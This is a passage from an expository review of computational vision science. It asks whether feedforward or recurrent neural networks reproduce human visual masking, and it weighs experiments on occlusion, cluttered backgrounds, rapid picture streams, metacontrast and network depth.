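How the model compares with people depends heavily on the SOA. In another experiment, 21 people did the task with SOAs of 20, 50 and 80 milliseconds and with no mask. Their accuracy rose as the SOA grew. The model's hit rate matched theirs between 50 and 80 milliseconds, and people outperformed it at longer SOAs. Serre and colleagues had estimated from delays in the visual cortex that feedback begins to contribute substantially when 40 to 60 milliseconds separate picture and mask, so the match is about where they would expect it.

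However, the model always receives the complete image and so has only one score, while the human score rises with the SOA. Any model whose score lies between the lowest and highest human scores will therefore match people at some SOA. Human accuracy at an SOA of 50 milliseconds was also only about 5% below accuracy without a mask, so a model that matches people at that SOA is not far from unmasked people either. Serre and colleagues left open whether feedback accounts for the remaining difference.

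Agreement on individual images is less likely to occur by chance. For each photograph, Serre and colleagues calculated the percentage of people who answered "animal" and the percentage of the model's 20 training runs that did. The two percentages correlated at 0.71 for heads, 0.84 for animals that filled the picture, 0.71 for animals at middle distance and 0.60 for distant ones.

These figures are impressive but overstate the similarity, because they cover photographs with and without animals. Suppose two observers are each right on 80% of the images, half of which contain animals, and their errors are independent. Their answers will still correlate at 0.36, since both say "animal" to most animals and "no animal" to most of the rest. Averaging over many people and many runs can raise the figure further. A correlation among the animal photographs alone would show better whether people and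 the model miss the same animals, though it could partly reflect animals so well camouflaged that any visual system would miss them.

The model's answers also differed clearly from people's in some cases. It found the animal in one photograph on every run, but only 25% of people did. Serre and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to the small number of training examples. In *How Deep is the Feature Analysis*, Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) concluded that people may rely on features of intermediate complexity in rapid categorisation, and that modern deep networks may use more complex ones. A network could therefore match the human score in a masked task by using features that people don't use.

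### Objects that take longer to recognise

Serre's model did worse as the photographs became more cluttered. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes from the supporting data that people also had more trouble with masks when the animals were far away. Researchers therefore asked whether masks do the most harm on pictures that a simple feedforward network fails to recognize. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012) predicted this with a model in which feedback strengthens signals weakened by occlusion or low contrast, so interrupting it should matter most for degraded images. The results of their masking experiment matched this prediction.

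In *Beyond core object recognition* (2019), Karim Rajaei and colleagues tested the idea using behaviour, brain recordings and networks. They placed black circles over pictures of camels, deer, cars and motorcycles, covering 0%, 60% or 80% of the object. The 0% pictures had circles beside the object, so the presence of circles alone could not explain a difference. Each picture appeared for 34 milliseconds. In half of the trials, a 17-millisecond blank and then a rapidly changing mask followed, so the SOA was 51 milliseconds.

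Fifteen people viewed the pictures during magnetoencephalography (MEG). For each millisecond, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish between two objects using the pattern of magnetic signals, then tested it on signals not used in training. This method is called decoding. In a separate task, sixteen people named the object by pressing one of four keys.

| | Object uncovered | 60% covered | 80% covered |
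|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding from MEG first above chance, no mask | 79 ms | 123 ms | Never |
| Decoding at its best, no mask | 139 ms | 199 ms | – |
| Effect of the mask on decoding | None significant | Lower from 185 to 237 ms | – |
| Effect of the mask on human accuracy | None significant | Lower | Lower |
| Feedforward network (AlexNet) compared with people | Similar | Worse | Worse |
| Recurrent network compared with people | Similar | Similar | Similar |

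With a mask, decoding of the 60% pictures never rose significantly above chance. The 80% pictures could not be decoded even without a mask, but people could still name those objects better than chance, so the failure probably reflects noise in the recordings.

Decoding started 44 milliseconds later for covered objects and peaked 60 milliseconds later, which suggests extra processing but could also mean that a weaker signal took longer to rise above the noise. To check, Rajaei and colleagues trained the classifier on uncovered objects and tested it on covered ones, then did the reverse. A weaker signal should make one direction work better than the other, but both worked about equally well. Patterns from uncovered objects also tended to match patterns that appeared later for covered ones, which points to a real delay. Others have found a delay too, which *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded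 object recognition by explaining-away* (2026) puts at 50 to 100 milliseconds across several kinds of experiment.

The researchers also trained the classifier at one moment and tested it at others. If information passes quickly from one stage to the next, a pattern learned at one moment soon stops working, but if activity circulates within a stage, the pattern should work for longer. Patterns for uncovered objects were short-lived until decoding peaked, while those for covered objects lasted much longer around the 200-millisecond peak. The mask removed this persistence. Rajaei and colleagues take this as a sign of recurrence within areas rather than long-range feedback, though they don't rule out long-range feedback.

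The researchers compared AlexNet, a feedforward network from 2012 with eight layers, to a recurrent network with five layers whose units repeatedly process their own output. Both had learned from the same 1.2 million photographs. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's features at two of the three levels of occlusion and tested it on the third. The recurrent network needed 13 rounds of recurrence to reach human accuracy on the 60% occluded pictures and 43 on the 80% occluded ones. Without recurrence, it did slightly worse than AlexNet.

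They also compared the networks with the brain. For every pair of conditions, they measured how much each network's responses differed and how much the MEG signals differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. Both networks matched the MEG data for uncovered objects, but only the recurrent one matched it for covered objects, starting at 138 milliseconds and peaking at 182. Neither network explained anything in the covered-object data that the other didn't between 80 and 150 milliseconds, but the recurrent network explained some of the data that the feedforward one didn't between 151 and 300 milliseconds.

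The match in timing is looser than it sounds, because the comparison correlated only the network's final features with the brain signals at every moment. This shows that the network's final result resembles late brain activity, but not that its rounds of recurrence follow the same course as the brain's response between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

A bigger problem with the choice of networks is that the recurrent network was a redescription of a 152-layer residual network, a feedforward network with shortcuts that carry signals past groups of layers. In effect, Rajaei and colleagues compared AlexNet's 8 layers with 152. They acknowledge this, and say that a much deeper feedforward network might also succeed and that the difference probably comes from the number of nonlinear operations. The experiment is good evidence that covered objects require more processing than AlexNet performs, but not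 that the additional processing has to be recurrent.

### Busy backgrounds and late responses

Seijdel, Loke and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, kept the object fully visible and varied its background. They cut birds, cats, fire hydrants, frisbees and suitcases out of photographs and placed each on plain grey or on one of three increasingly complex backgrounds. The complex backgrounds were real scenes, scrambled to keep their general texture but remove anything recognisable. The picture appeared for 34 milliseconds, and in half of the trials a series of masks followed immediately.

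Without a mask, people were right 96 to 97% of the time on every background. With a mask, accuracy dropped further as the background became busier. Seijdel and colleagues warn that this behaviour alone doesn't show that busy backgrounds require the processing that a mask interrupts. The busy pictures may have been harder even without a mask, but scores so close to 100% left no room for a difference to show. The mask may have revealed that difference by lowering overall accuracy.

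The EEG recordings avoid this ceiling. Brain signals at 94 to 110 milliseconds did not depend on the mask or the complexity of the background, but they differed between backgrounds from about 120 milliseconds. A classifier trained on five other people could identify the object's category from about 92 milliseconds when the background was grey or simple, but only from about 155 milliseconds when it was most complex. These results come from the first 40 participants. In a second group of 20, the classifier succeeded on unmasked trials only when the background was grey, and a simulation suggested that the group was too small. The evidence for this delay is therefore weaker than the evidence for the delay with covered objects.

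Seijdel and colleagues then gave the pictures to two families of networks. The first was CORnet, whose layers are modelled on areas of the visual cortex. Accuracy dropped more between the grey and the busiest background in the feedforward version, CORnet-Z, than in CORnet-S, which has recurrence and shortcuts. The researchers trained ten copies of each, and the test statistic implies that every copy of CORnet-S lost less accuracy than every copy of CORnet-Z. The second family consisted of feedforward residual networks with 10, 18 and 34 layers. The 34-layer network beat the 10-layer one by an equally clear margin, without any recurrence. This fits the finding in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (2020) that a very deep feedforward network can represent an object separately from its background.

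In the covered-object and busy-background experiments, the pictures that delayed the brain's response were also harder for people to recognise. Kar and colleagues (2019) separated the delay from the difficulty. They found images that monkeys and people recognise well but feedforward networks of the time misclassified, and paired them with control images that the monkeys recognised equally well. They then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last major stage of the object-recognition pathway. Enough information to identify the object emerged there about 30 milliseconds later for the misclassified images than for the control images.

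The images were equally easy for the monkeys, so greater difficulty can't explain the delay. The delay also doesn't depend on what a mask does. It is the best evidence here that the brain does something after its first response that a shallow feedforward network leaves out. The networks' features also predicted the late responses poorly. Very deep feedforward networks and shallower recurrent ones predicted them better, but recurrence again had no clear advantage over depth.

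### Size, recurrence and errors in 2025

Adding recurrent connections often makes a network larger. CORnet-S, for example, has more layers and many more weights than CORnet-Z, so its success on busy backgrounds could come from its recurrence or its size. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*. They compared nine recurrent and six feedforward networks, with 4.5 million to about 110 million weights. For two of the network families, they built a deeper feedforward version roughly as large as the biggest recurrent one.

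In an online experiment, 218 people sorted pictures into eight categories in 17 conditions, one with a plain grey background and 16 with clutter, occlusion, missing parts or scrambled detail. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by either a mask or a blank. Masks significantly lowered accuracy in the harder conditions (those with average accuracy under 90%) but not in the easier ones. Masks tended to lower accuracy more in conditions where people took longer to answer, with a correlation of 0.92.

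Maniquet and colleagues treat both measures as signs of recurrent processing, and Maniquet (2025) does the same when using them as a benchmark for a brain-imaging experiment. But difficulty alone could produce the correlation, since people take longer to identify a hard picture and are more likely to get it wrong when a mask interrupts their processing of it.

Recurrent networks had no advantage in the difficult conditions, though they should have if the original reasoning is right. Larger networks were more accurate (r = 0.69), and recurrence made no significant difference after controlling for size. VGG16, a large feedforward network from 2014, scored about 10% higher than the others on average. Its pattern of difficulty across conditions was also the closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.85.

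Under this design, masked people should also make errors similar to those of feedforward networks, and removing the mask should make their errors more like those of recurrent networks. Maniquet and colleagues tested this by counting how often people and networks confused each category with every other category. They excluded correct answers so that two observers could not appear similar just because both were usually right.

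| Average correlation with human confusions | People with a mask | People without a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward networks | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Recurrent networks | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Agreement between two halves of the human data | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Feedforward networks matched people better in both cases, which contradicts the prediction for unmasked people. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones matched human confusions worse (r = −0.84), although they were generally more accurate.

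Removing the mask did, however, raise the recurrent networks' correlation with people by 0.15 and the feedforward networks' by only 0.06, which is the direction the theory predicts. But without a mask, the feedforward networks already agreed with people as well as one half of the human data agreed with the other, so their correlation could hardly have risen further. People also found much the same conditions hard with and without a mask, as Maniquet and colleagues note, which makes the data poorly suited to detecting a shift.

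Their networks ran for five time steps and gave an answer only at the end, and none had been trained on pictures designed to require recurrence. The results are evidence against these forms of recurrence being a better model of human errors, but they don't rule out other forms. They also provide little evidence about the far larger vision systems in use in 2026. They do undermine the idea that we can tell whether a network has the same kind of connections as the brain by how closely it resembles masked or unmasked people.

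### What the comparison takes for granted about the mask

A match between masked people and a feedforward network supports the original reasoning only if the mask limits people to the feedforward sweep. Most of these experiments used an SOA of about 50 milliseconds, which by Zhaoping's estimates probably leaves time for a round of feedback. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* notes that feedforward and recurrent activity overlap in space and time soon after the first sweep, and that recurrence contributes to recognition even when objects are in plain view. Masked people may therefore be using some recurrence, even on easy pictures.

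The label "feedforward" is also ambiguous when applied to a model. The complex units in Serre's model select the largest of their inputs in a single step. In the brain, groups of neurons might do this by competing until the strongest wins, which requires recurrent connections. Serre and colleagues accept that local loops within an area may contribute to rapid recognition. If so, their model reproduces the outcome of some recurrent processing without using recurrent connections, and its success does not show that the brain's rapid recognition is purely feedforward.

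The mask may also disrupt more than recurrent processing, since the recordings from face-selective neurons showed that a mask can cut short the feedforward signal itself. Rajaei and colleagues argue that a purely feedforward explanation of masking doesn't fit their results. If their mask had disrupted the forward signal, it should also have harmed recognition of uncovered objects, but it had no significant effect there.

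This doesn't follow if uncovered objects provide more information than the task requires. A fully visible motorcycle has wheels, handlebars and a seat, and any one of these is enough to tell it from a camel, a deer and probably a car, so losing half the signal would make little difference. With 60% of the motorcycle covered, the same loss might remove the only useful part. A mask that merely weakened the feedforward signal would then harm recognition of covered objects but not of uncovered ones, as Rajaei and colleagues found.

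One way to test this explanation is to give a feedforward network weakened versions of the same pictures, with lower contrast or added noise, and see whether its accuracy drops mainly for the covered objects. If it does, the mask's selective effect on people's accuracy is not evidence for recurrence, though the delays in the brain recordings would still need explaining. None of these comparisons simulated the mask by weakening the picture.

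## Showing the mask to the network

To simulate masking directly, researchers have to show the network the target and then the mask. A feedforward network that takes one image at a time can't show backward masking, because it keeps no trace of the target for the mask to disrupt.

Averaging the frames before passing them to the network avoids this problem. If a picture of a chair lasts two frames and a noise mask lasts eight, the averaged image contains the chair at a fifth of its contrast, covered in noise, and the network may well fail to recognize it. If each lasts five frames, the chair keeps half its contrast. Accuracy should therefore rise with the SOA, as it does in people. But the average is the same whether the noise comes before or after the chair, so this procedure only measures how well a network recognizes objects in faint, noisy pictures.

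Some networks respond to such pictures much as people do. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human* (2025) tested contrast masking, in which a background pattern makes a faint striped patch harder to see. The responses of two large image networks, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, roughly matched how human thresholds rise with background contrast, especially when the background was noise. However, the patch and the background appeared together in one image, so the study did not test masks that appear after the patch.

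### What a fading memory can do

For a later image to interfere with an earlier one, the network has to carry something over from one step to the next. A toy example shows how little is needed. Let e be the evidence for the target, and let it change at each step by

e(t) = 0.8·e(t−1) + s(t)

where s is 1 while the target is on and 0 while the mask is on. Starting from 0, e is 1.8 after 2 steps of the target and about 4.5 after 10. Five masked steps later, these values have fallen to about 0.6 and 1.5, so the target that had longer before the mask still has more evidence behind it.

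This holds for every SOA. After n steps of the target, e is 5·(1 − 0.8ⁿ), which grows with n, and five masked steps always multiply it by 0.33. A different rate of fading would change the size of the effect but not its direction. Any memory that simply fills up while the target is on and fades afterwards therefore gives monotonic masking, so a monotonic curve is weak evidence that a network works like the visual system.

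Replacing the mask in this example with a blank screen would also give the same result, because the result depends only on how long the target was on. To show that the mask itself matters, an experiment needs trials with the same target duration and no mask.

### Completing an object before the mask arrives

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) included such trials in their experiment with people and then gave the mask to a network. Twenty-one people looked at a fixation point for 500 milliseconds, then a picture for 25 to 150 milliseconds, then either a grey screen or a noise mask for another 500 milliseconds. They had to say whether the picture showed an animal, a chair, a face, a fruit or a vehicle, so guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Most pictures showed only fragments of the object, as though seen through a few randomly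 placed holes.

Without a mask, people were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when only about 10% was. The mask affected accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest SOAs, but severely lowered it for fragments at SOAs up to 100 milliseconds. The picture stayed on until the mask replaced it, so people also saw it for longer at longer SOAs. But without a mask, seeing the picture for longer helped only a little, so the mask caused most of the drop at short SOAs.

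Fragments also take the brain longer to process. Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014), in *A role for recurrent processing in object completion*, recorded from electrodes implanted in 18 people with epilepsy and found that signals distinguishing the categories emerged about 100 milliseconds later for fragments than for whole objects. In the later study, the researchers showed 650 of the same fragmented images to 33 other people, with masks at various SOAs. Among images of the category that an electrode preferred, the mask tended to have a larger effect on those with later brain responses (r = 0.37), even after allowing for each image's difficulty. The correlation is modest and rests on two electrodes, but it links the mask's effect to processing time, which accuracy alone could not do.

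The network began as AlexNet, whose seventh layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, or features, for each picture. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort whole objects into the five categories using these features, then tested it on fragments of other objects. The classifier did much better than chance, but worse than people when less than 40% of the object was visible.

They then connected the 4,096 units to one another to form a Hopfield network, a kind of memory whose weights make certain patterns of activity stable. For example, a network of four units can store the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1 and restore it when one value is wrong. The weight between two units is +1 if their stored values agree and −1 if they differ. If the network starts at +1, +1, −1, +1, the last unit is wrong. Each unit multiplies the other units' values by its weights to them, adds the results and takes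 the sign of the total. The last unit's total is −3, so it flips to −1, and the other three keep their signs, which restores the stored pattern.

Tang and colleagues set the weights by a more elaborate method, so that the features of each whole object formed a stable pattern. They did not tune any weights on fragments. A fragment's features set the starting state, with each unit reduced to one of two values, and the network then updated itself by

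h(t) = f(W·h(t−1))

where h is the state of the 4,096 units, W holds the weights between them, and f keeps each value between −1 and 1. The updates continued until no unit changed sign. As the network ran, the fragments' features moved towards those of whole objects in the right category, and accuracy rose to 57%, significantly better than AlexNet alone. The network's pattern of success across individual objects also became more like people's, although people remained much better at recognising faces.

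To simulate masking, Tang and colleagues passed the mask from the human experiment through AlexNet and fed its sixth-layer features into the recurrent layer after a set number of steps. They then classified the resulting mixture of fragment and mask. The network's accuracy fell from 58% with an SOA of 256 steps to 37% with an SOA of 2 steps, still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

Tang and colleagues caution that steps cannot be compared directly with milliseconds. To plot the two curves together, they place step 0 at 25 milliseconds and step 256 at 150, and space the other steps evenly between them. This makes each step about half a millisecond long, but only because they chose to align the ends. The plot can show only that both curves rise, and the curve in the toy example of a fading memory also rises.

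The result goes beyond that example in one respect. The fragment only sets the network's starting state, so a longer SOA gives the network more time to complete the object without showing it the fragment for longer. This completion process is close to what a mask is usually thought to interrupt. But a mask at step 2 both cuts the process short and adds misleading features. The network's accuracy without a mask rises over time, so stopping it after two steps would lower accuracy even if nothing replaced the fragment. The 21-point drop doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

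The new connections also run only among units near the top of the network. The mask doesn't change how the earlier layers respond to the fragment, and those layers receive no feedback. The network therefore doesn't test Lamme's more specific claim that a mask interrupts the exchange of signals between higher and lower visual areas.

### Streams of pictures that mask one another

Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, let successive images interact throughout a network. They used rapid serial visual presentation, in which photographs follow one another in the same place without gaps, so each masks its neighbours. Thirty-six people read a category name, such as "flowers", watched six photographs for 13, 40, 80 or 160 milliseconds each, and said whether any belonged to the category. A quarter of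 the streams contained no such target, and the target was never first or last. People's sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5 at 13 milliseconds, significantly above chance, and rose with longer durations.

BLnet has sideways connections within its layers but no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Two related networks, B and B-D, are purely feedforward. B has 11 million weights, and B-D matches BLnet's 28.9 million. The researchers reset all three networks before each photograph. They also built BLnext, which has the same weights as BLnet but is not reset, so activity from one photograph carries over to the next. They had to slightly change how BLnext rescales its activity so that it could run for more than the eight steps BLnet was trained for.

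The networks had not learned most of the categories in the experiment, so Sörensen and colleagues collected example photographs of each category from the web and used the network's average output for the ten most relevant as a template. The network's evidence for a target was the highest correlation between its output and the template at any point in the stream. They calculated d′ from how well this evidence separated streams with a target from streams without one.

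| | Sideways connections | State carries over between photographs | d′ compared with people, 13 to 80 ms | Agreement with people on individual streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and B-D | No | No | Much higher | Lower |
| BLnet | Yes | No | Much higher | Higher |
| BLnext | Yes | Yes | Similar | Higher |

Networks that processed each photograph in isolation were too accurate to match human performance. Even after a single step, BLnet outperformed people who had 80 milliseconds per photograph. BLnext has the same weights but did much worse, so most of the difference must come from the traces of other photographs. This is the clearest evidence so far that keeping a memory of earlier images causes masking in a deep network.

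BLnext's match to average human scores is less impressive because its d′ rises with the number of steps per photograph, and the researchers did not fix in advance how many steps correspond to 13 milliseconds. The match between Serre's model and people at one SOA is limited for much the same reason.

A harder test is whether the same streams are difficult for the network and for people, and whether the network needs more steps to match people's answers at longer durations. BLnext passed the second part, as its answers after few steps agreed best with people's at 13 milliseconds and its answers after more steps agreed best at 40 and 80. BLnet did not show this progression, but overall its answers agreed with people's on individual streams as well as BLnext's did. Much of the agreement must therefore come from how recognisable the photographs are, which a network can capture without any masking.

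Sörensen and colleagues also tested adaptation, in which a unit that has recently been active responds less. In their simpler version, a unit's activity a depends on its input minus a suppression term s:

a(t) = f(input(t) − 0.7·s(t))

s(t) = 0.96·s(t−1) + 0.04·a(t−1)

Here f sets negative values to zero. If a unit's activity stayed at 1 for ten steps, s would reach about 0.34 and reduce the unit's next input by about 0.23. The suppression builds up while a photograph is on and fades afterwards, which weakens the response to an old photograph and helps a new one stand out. A second version, called power-law adaptation, combines a fast and a slow suppression term and weakens the response less when a photograph stays on for a long time.

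BLnext was barely above chance on streams of photographs from the categories the networks had learned when it had one step per photograph. It improved with more steps, and improved further with adaptation. Adaptation gave no such benefit to networks that were reset between photographs, so it seems to help by clearing away activity left over from earlier ones. Without adaptation, BLnext agreed best with people's answers at 13 milliseconds when it had six steps per photograph. With power-law adaptation it needed only two, though overall agreement was about as good either way.

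Two discrepancies remain. At two steps, the version with power-law adaptation has a d′ of about 1, twice the human value at 13 milliseconds. BLnext never reaches human performance at 160 milliseconds, perhaps because traces of earlier photographs linger too long or because the change that let it run longer damaged it.

The choice of masks may also matter. Photographs are fairly weak masks, and Sörensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's performance fell to chance at 13 milliseconds when patterned masks replaced the distracting photographs. Each target in a stream has photographs before and after it, so the scores combine forward and backward masking. Such a stream also can't vary the SOA separately from the target's duration.

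### Why some curves dip

Tang's network and BLnext both do better with more time, as a fading memory would. Neither study tested metacontrast, which produces a U-shaped curve. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* reports that this curve usually reaches its lowest point at an SOA between 20 and 100 milliseconds. Reports of a U-shaped curve from a deep network trained on photographs are hard to find, and there may be none.

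Much smaller models have produced such curves for decades. The earlier toy example can produce one if the target is able to resist the mask. Suppose a brief target leaves a trace of 1 that shrinks by a fifth at each step, and a brief mask of strength 0.5 erases the trace only if less than 0.5 of it is left. Let visibility be the sum of the trace over time. A mask after one, two or three steps has no effect, because the trace is still at least 0.51, and visibility reaches its full value of 5. After four steps the trace is down to 0.41, so a mask erases it and visibility is only about 3. A mask after ten steps erases the little that is left, and visibility is about 4.5.

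Hermens and Ernst report that the psychologist Gregory Francis named this mechanism mask blocking. According to his analysis, many models can produce a U-shaped curve if their units' activity decays and cannot fall below zero. Hermens and Ernst's model has both properties, and they found a target and mask for which it produces such a curve. Excitation between neighbouring units sustains the target's activity after the target disappears, and a nearby mask can suppress that activity only once it has weakened.

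*Common-onset masking simulated with a distributed-code model* (Bridgeman, 2008) uses a row of 30 simulated neurons. Each inhibits three neighbours on either side, and each round of inhibition stands for 30 milliseconds. A stimulus sends ripples along the row, because inhibiting one neuron releases the next from inhibition. At first, the target's activity is confined to its own position, so a mask beside it does little harm. A few rounds later, much of the information about the target lies just beyond its edges, where the mask falls. Later still, the information has spread over so many neurons that the mask can disrupt only a small part of it. Bridgeman measures visibility by how closely the activity of the whole row resembles the activity the target produces alone.

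A more realistic model suggests that feedback and inhibition both matter. *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* (Silverstein, 2015) simulated spiking neurons in V1 and V2, the next visual area. The target counted as potentially visible if its pattern became fully active in both areas. When the target was a line between two parallel lines, the model produced a U-shaped curve. With a noise mask, the curve was somewhat U-shaped when the mask was as strong as the target and monotonic when the mask was stronger, which fits the human pattern.

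Masking in Silverstein's model also occurred without feedback connections, so it did not depend on interrupting feedback and could work mainly through inhibition. Removing the connections strengthened masking, because feedback from V2 normally helps the target's pattern survive inhibition from the mask.

*Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* also obtained a U-shaped curve from inhibition. In that model, masking was strongest when the target disappeared just as the mask appeared or disappeared, so a long mask produced two dips. Human experiments have found double dips too. A double dip is a much more specific prediction than a single U, and a deep network could be tested against it.

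The layout of the mask offers another such test. In experiments by Herzog and colleagues, people judged the offset between two short vertical lines shown for 20 milliseconds and followed by a grating. They were correct about 58% of the time when the grating had 5 elements, but about 91% when it had more than 11. A fading memory does not explain why the larger mask does less harm. In Hermens and Ernst's model, the grating's edges cause the strongest inhibition, so a wide grating interferes less because its edges are further from the target. Hermens and Ernst found that Bridgeman's model could not reproduce this effect, although it accounts well for the effects of timing.

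In BLnext, activity decays and cannot go below zero, and neighbouring positions are connected, so the network might produce a U-shaped curve with the right target and mask. Tang's network is less promising because its mask interacts with the target only after AlexNet has discarded most of the information about exact position. The older models, by contrast, represent simple lines or abstract patterns and cannot recognise a photograph, so nobody can compare their errors with people's on natural images.

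Even the human curve may reflect more than one process. *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of ‘Stopped Processing’* describes experiments in which people rated how visible a bar was and also said whether the bars beside it had appeared at the same time or later. Visibility rose with SOA when they judged the bars to be successive and fell when they judged them to be simultaneous. The U-shaped curve appeared only in the average over both kinds of trial. Hermens and Ernst also note a finding by Francis and Herzog that changing only the mask can make two masking curves cross, which suggests at least two processes. A network could therefore fit the average curve with the wrong mechanism.

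### Object substitution and priming

Soon after Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink argued that object substitution masking requires feedback, Francis and Hermens obtained similar curves from older models without feedback. Di Lollo and colleagues objected that these simulations represented stronger attention by weakening the mask, and that the condition with the strongest attention had no mask at all. Hermens and Ernst report that the simulations then led to an experiment designed to distinguish between the theories, and that Di Lollo's recurrent model did better than all the others.

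Bridgeman answered the objection differently, by representing attention as time. People respond faster to things they attend to, so the model adds up activity over 4 rounds of inhibition for an attended target and over 8 or 12 for less attended ones. With more rounds, masking became stronger and lasted longer, much as it does when people have to watch more items. The model also passed a control test in which the mask began up to 90 milliseconds before the target and ended with it. Making the mask longer barely changed the target's visibility.

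This shows that inhibition within one layer can imitate most of the effect, but the modeller has to set how much attention the target gets, which a full model would have to work out from the number of items on the screen. Mask blocking may not be enough either, since *Visual masking* cites further work by Francis indicating that models based on it cannot explain masks that appear at the same time as the target. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* argues that feedforward accounts fail even for ordinary metacontrast.

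Researchers have rarely used deep networks to investigate this dispute. Tang's network and BLnext both lack connections from later layers back to earlier ones, so neither could be used to test Di Lollo's explanation without modification. A suitable network would need such connections and some way of selecting one item among many. An experimenter could then add items to the display and see whether four lingering dots became a stronger mask.

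Masked priming, in which a hidden stimulus changes the response to a later one, is also largely untested. The closest work is on written words. *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account* (2023) compares networks with human form priming, where seeing one string of letters affects how quickly people recognise a similar one. An ordinary convolutional network can predict priming from the similarity of its responses to the two strings, but it has no memory, so it can't show the first string surviving a mask.

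Testing that would require a network with memory that receives a prime, a mask and a target in succession. The researcher would shorten the prime until the network could no longer classify it after the mask, then check whether a prime related to the target still reduced the number of steps needed to classify the target. A positive result would show that the network, like humans, can be influenced by a stimulus it cannot identify, whether or not this has anything to do with consciousness.

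## Whether the match requires recurrence

The two networks that produced masking, BLnext and the one built by Tang and colleagues, are both recurrent, but this does not show that a network needs recurrence to match human vision. A recurrent network may also succeed because of its size, as CORnet-S may, or because its steps allow extra rounds of processing. Researchers have to separate these advantages from recurrence itself before they can attribute the match to recurrence.

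### Recurrent networks against enlarged feedforward ones

Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recognise computer-drawn digits covered by fragments of other digits. Every network had two hidden layers between the input and the output. The feedforward network, B, had only bottom-up connections. BL added sideways connections within each layer, BT added top-down connections from the second layer to the first, and BLT had both. The recurrent networks ran for four time steps while the picture stayed on.

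Because the recurrent connections added weights, Spoerer and colleagues also tested two larger feedforward networks, B-F with twice as many filters and B-K with larger filters. Neither matched the recurrent networks on covered digits, although B-F had slightly more weights than BLT. B-K had learned the digits well enough, since after training on heavily covered digits it misread only 0.34% of uncovered ones, fewer than any other network.

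Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, got similar results with handwritten digits, clothes and household objects, including pairs of images that imitated the view from two eyes. They added another feedforward network, B-D, with four hidden layers and as many weights as BL, but the recurrent networks still did better.

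### Counting layers and steps

Matching the number of weights leaves another difference, which unrolling makes visible. Take the single recurrent unit from the first section, with an input weight of 1 and a weight of 0.5 from the unit to itself. If the input x stays on for three steps, three separate units can do the same work:

a = f(x)

b = f(x + 0.5·a)

c = f(x + 0.5·b)

With x at 1, units a, b and c have activities of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the same as the recurrent unit's states at its three steps. Signals only go forward, from a to b to c. This version needs three units instead of one and five weights instead of two, though several of the five are copies.

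Computational depth is the largest number of successive weighted, nonlinear transformations between a network's input and its output. The longest route here passes through a, b and c, so the depth is 3, counting one layer plus two trips round the loop. A second layer with its own loop would make the depth 4, because the longest route would pass through one more layer but still include only two trips round a loop. If the second layer also sent signals back to the first, a signal could pass through both layers at every step, and the depth would be 6.

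The same count, with the output layer included, gives the depths in this table. The errors are those that Spoerer and colleagues report.

| Network | Weights | Computational depth | Errors on heavily covered digits | Errors on five overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9,898 | 3 | 75.6% | 19.6% |
| B-F (more filters) | 38,218 | 3 | 68.5% | 16.5% |
| B-K (larger filters) | 26,794 | 3 | 29.6% | 14.0% |
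| BT (top-down) | 19,114 | 9 | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| BL (sideways) | 28,330 | 6 | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| BLT (both) | 37,546 | 9 | 9.3% | 11.5% |

The recurrent networks were two or three times as deep as the feedforward networks they beat. B-D reduced this difference in depth but didn't remove it, since B-D has a depth of 5 and the recurrent networks in the same study have depths of 6 or 9. Depth alone doesn't explain the results, however, because BT is deeper than BL but did worse, and B-K beat BT on overlapping digits. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that sideways connections and larger filters both help a unit use information from neighbouring parts of the image, which BT can get only through the layer above.

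Unrolling also works when the picture changes. Suppose a receives the target (x = 1) while b and c receive a blank (x = 0). Their activities are then 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the same fading trace that the recurrent unit produces. BLnext could be unrolled in the same way, with each photograph in the stream entering at a different depth, and the unrolled network would have the same d′ and make the same mistakes. A feedforward network can therefore show backward masking, provided the target and the mask can enter it one after the other.

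### Twenty-three networks and two overlapping objects

In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Byungwoo Kang and colleagues compared 23 architectures, all trained on images of partly hidden objects. Each image showed two items from four kinds (T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots), rotated at random and placed so that the front item hid 50 to 75% of the one behind. In the main task, the network had to name both items.

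The basic recurrent network had three recurrent convolutional layers, then another recurrent layer and an output layer. It ran for two, five or ten steps, and identified the front object at the next-to-last step and the hidden object at the last. The basic feedforward network had the same number of layers and identified both objects at once. A much larger feedforward network had twelve convolutional layers and four times as many units in each layer.

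Among networks with equal numbers of layers, the recurrent ones performed better. A control with all the weights of a recurrent network, but run for only a single step, did worse than every other recurrent network and every feedforward one. Extra steps improved accuracy without adding weights. But the large feedforward network outperformed most of the recurrent networks and came close to the best one, which ran for ten steps.

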